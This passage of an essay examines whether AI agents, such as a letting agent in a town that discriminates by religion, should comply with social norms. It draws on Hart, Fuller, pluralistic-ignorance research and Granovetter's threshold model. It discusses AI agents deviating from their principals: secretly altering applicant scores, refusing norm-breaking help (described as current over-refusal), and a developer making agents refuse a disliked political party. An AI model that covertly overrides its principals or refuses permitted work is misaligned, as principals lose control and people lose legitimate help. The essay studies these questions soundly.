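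Hart seems to have the better argument about unjust content. South Africa's Group Areas Act of 1950 was a published statute that assigned residential areas to racial groups, with no sign of the hesitation Fuller expected. But procedure offers some protection against secret or arbitrary oppression. *Spirit without Letter*, a later contribution to the debate, argues that neither man's concept of law covers a kind of Nazi law it calls "Volkish", and that both concepts are incompatible with a bullying form of oppression at the core of Nazism.

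A developer could test Fuller's idea on the letting agent by having it publish a reason for every rejection. If the town's landlords were ashamed of the practice, some would probably give it up. If they weren't, the agent would publish "wrong religion" each time. Worse, a language model can easily produce a respectable pretext, such as doubts about a family's income, which would remove the pressure Fuller was counting on.

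### Norms that most people privately reject

The landlords might all dislike the practice but follow it because each wrongly thinks the others support it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. People hide their views to avoid disapproval, so others misjudge what they think. In 1968, for example, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white people supported segregation.

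In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found this pattern among married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly make the final decision on whether their wives take a job. They recruited 500 men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and gathered them in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many in their group had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

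The researchers then told half the men the true figure. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. About 32 percent of the men who learned the figure chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who did not. The whole difference came from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. Among those who had not learned the figure, 6 percent said their wife had applied for a job outside the home and 1 percent said she had been to an interview. These rates were 10 and 5 percentage points higher among the men who had learned the figure. The study was too small to establish whether more wives found work, and the researchers reached only about three-quarters of the original sample.

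In a national survey of about 1,500 married men, 82 percent supported women's right to work outside the home and 92 percent underestimated that support. To check whether men were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, the researchers gave some participants a list of policies and asked only how many they supported, so that nobody revealed his view on any one policy. They compared the totals with totals from a list without women's work, and estimated support at 80 percent.

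The statement about "allowing" women to work is fairly weak, because a man could agree with it while hoping that his own wife stays at home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the misperception among students in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns for questions about how women's work affects the family. So the results don't show that Saudi men misjudge each other's views on every aspect of women's work.

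An agent that learned from visible behaviour would misread these men. In the national survey, only 4 percent had a wife who worked outside the home, which looks like strong evidence of a rule. Visible sanctions could mislead the agent further. Suppose that in a group of 30, the four men who oppose such work criticise anyone whose wife takes a job, and the other 26 keep quiet. The agent would then observe only hostile reactions. It would correctly expect criticism but greatly overestimate how many people hold the norm and how hard it would be to change.

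If the agent acted on what it had learned, it would make the mistake harder to correct. A recruiting agent might offer women only jobs they could do from home. Fewer women would work outside the home, and men would have even less reason to doubt that their neighbours object. Bursztyn and colleagues tested the opposite approach with a survey company that offered about 300 women recruits a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in malls for 20 percent more pay. Some of the women were first told that 82 percent of men supported such work. Only 18 percent of the others chose the malls, and the share was 15 percentage points higher among those who were told.

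An AI recruiter could easily pass on the same fact if someone had collected it by asking people in private. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper describes a similar hypothetical task, in which an agent runs a social media platform and gives users accurate information about how views in their community are distributed. But this remedy works only where most people already reject the norm. Many slaveholders sincerely believed in slavery, and an accurate poll of them would only have confirmed that their neighbours agreed.

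### Whether compliant agents would slow reform

When people sincerely support an unjust norm, reform has often begun with someone breaking it openly. In February 1960, four black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed when the staff refused to serve them. Similar protests spread through the South, and in 1964 Congress banned segregation in such places. An agent that always complied with norms would never have sat down, and one that also enforced them might have stopped trading with any restaurant that served the students.

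A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much one person's compliance can matter. Suppose the town has ten landlords. One will rent to the minority whatever the others do, another will once one landlord has done so, a third once two have, and so on. The first landlord's decision leads the second to follow, then the third, until all ten rent to anyone. Now suppose the second landlord hands his properties to a perfectly compliant agent. The third landlord is waiting for two others and sees only one, so the change stops there. If the tenth landlord had used the agent instead, the other nine would still have changed.

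Compliant agents could also speed up reform once a community has officially changed its rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper points out that a stable legal order can revise its classifications without collapsing, and mentions laws that require businesses to serve customers of all races. People may resist such a law for years, but compliant agents would follow it at once, even if they worked for landlords who opposed it.

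That also doesn't mean agents should break norms themselves. Most violations have nothing to do with reform, and a model that misjudged which norms are unjust could repeat its mistake in millions of decisions. The Greensboro students risked arrest and assault, which gave other people a reason to take them seriously, but an AI agent risks little, and any penalty would fall mostly on its owner.

The argument is more persuasive about people who want to break an unjust norm and need an agent's help. A landlord who wants to rent to everyone may depend on software to advertise the flats and draw up the leases. If every available agent refuses, he can hardly act on his conscience. Current models already refuse most requests for help getting around bad rules, and Lazar thinks training them to obey their own rules has made them enforce rules on users too readily.

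### Four safeguards

A developer could have agents follow only norms that are open to revision. This would exempt the letting agent from the town's informal practice, since the families cannot challenge it in any council or court. But it would also exempt the agent from harmless customs such as queueing, which no official body can revise either. And it would not exempt the agent from an unjust law that a legislature could repeal but doesn't. From 1789 onward, Americans could have amended their constitution to abolish slavery, but they did so only in 1865, and the slaves had no vote.

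Another safeguard is to let agents openly refuse to follow a norm but never secretly violate it. The letting agent would tell the company that it won't screen applicants by religion, rather than quietly altering their scores. The company could then do the screening itself or find other software, so people would stay in control and know what the agent had done. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper says agents should distinguish deliberate deviations, meant to contest a norm, from unintended misalignment. Its compliance measure doesn't make this distinction, so developers would have to record open refusals separately.

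Open refusal has little effect if the company can easily replace the agent, but may have too much if it can't. If one developer's model handled most of the country's lettings, its refusals could suddenly change the housing market. That would be welcome in this town, but the same developer could also make its agents refuse to serve a political party the developer disliked.

Agents could instead report their objections to the person or company they work for and let them decide. The Knight Institute paper suggests something close to this when it asks agents to tell their principals about the expected normative costs and benefits of an action. The letting agent might tell a landlord that some neighbours will stop speaking to him if he rents to a minority family, but that most residents privately wouldn't mind. This information would be useful to a landlord who follows the norm reluctantly, but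 it wouldn't help the families if the landlord shares the town's prejudice and tells the agent to reject them.

A floor of rights would protect them even then. The developer, or preferably a legislature, would list a few things that no agent may do, whatever the local norms, such as denying someone housing because of religion. Fuller's advice on drafting constitutions suggests keeping the list short. He thought that constitutions should generally impose only those substantive limits on government that most people can see the need for, and he criticised postwar constitutions for including economic and political measures that lacked such support.

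A floor of rights protects people only from wrongs that its drafters recognised, and it can even protect a wrong. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the United States Supreme Court relied partly on the constitutional right to property when it ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. A floor still seems to offer the families the most reliable protection. But open refusal and reporting are more useful against injustices that the drafters overlooked, because they draw attention to a doubtful case before anyone has agreed on a rule.

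### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose building some of this protection into how AI systems represent norms. They object that a list of preferences can't distinguish moral progress from arbitrary change. Such a list would record that a society once preferred slavery and later preferred abolition, but would omit the moral principles that made the change an improvement. A "thick" model of value would include the reasons for a norm, its social meaning and its connections to other norms.

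They describe four ways to restrict what counts as a value or norm without deciding in advance which ones people should hold:

- The model can limit what a value may be about, for example by excluding wealth when people want it only as a means to something else.
- It can require a connection to real life, such as a community's acceptance of the norm or the norm's origin in a legitimate process.
- It can test a norm's fitness, for instance by asking whether people could justify it to one another with reasons nobody could reasonably reject.
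- It can require a new norm to improve on an old one, perhaps by correcting an error.

The town's norm would pass a test based only on community acceptance but fail the test of justification, since the families could reasonably reject it. Equal treatment could also count as an improvement if the old practice rested on a false belief, such as that minority tenants don't pay their rent. The proposal therefore protects the families only if its designers choose the right tests and include the families among the people to whom the town owes a justification. That choice is defensible, but it is the same kind of moral commitment as a floor of rights.

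Edelman and colleagues also describe Moral Graph Elicitation, developed by Klingefjord and others. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in deciding. Participants then judge which of two values it would be wiser to follow in a given situation, and an algorithm combines their judgments. Some people began by quoting the Bible against abortion and, after reflection, named considerations such as whether the girl could consult mentors she trusted. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

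Interviews of this kind might expose pluralistic ignorance, because people can say what they think without their neighbours listening. They protect less against sincere prejudice. If most residents believed that a wise landlord puts his neighbours' comfort first, the algorithm would rank that value highly, and the residents might well call the process fair. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.
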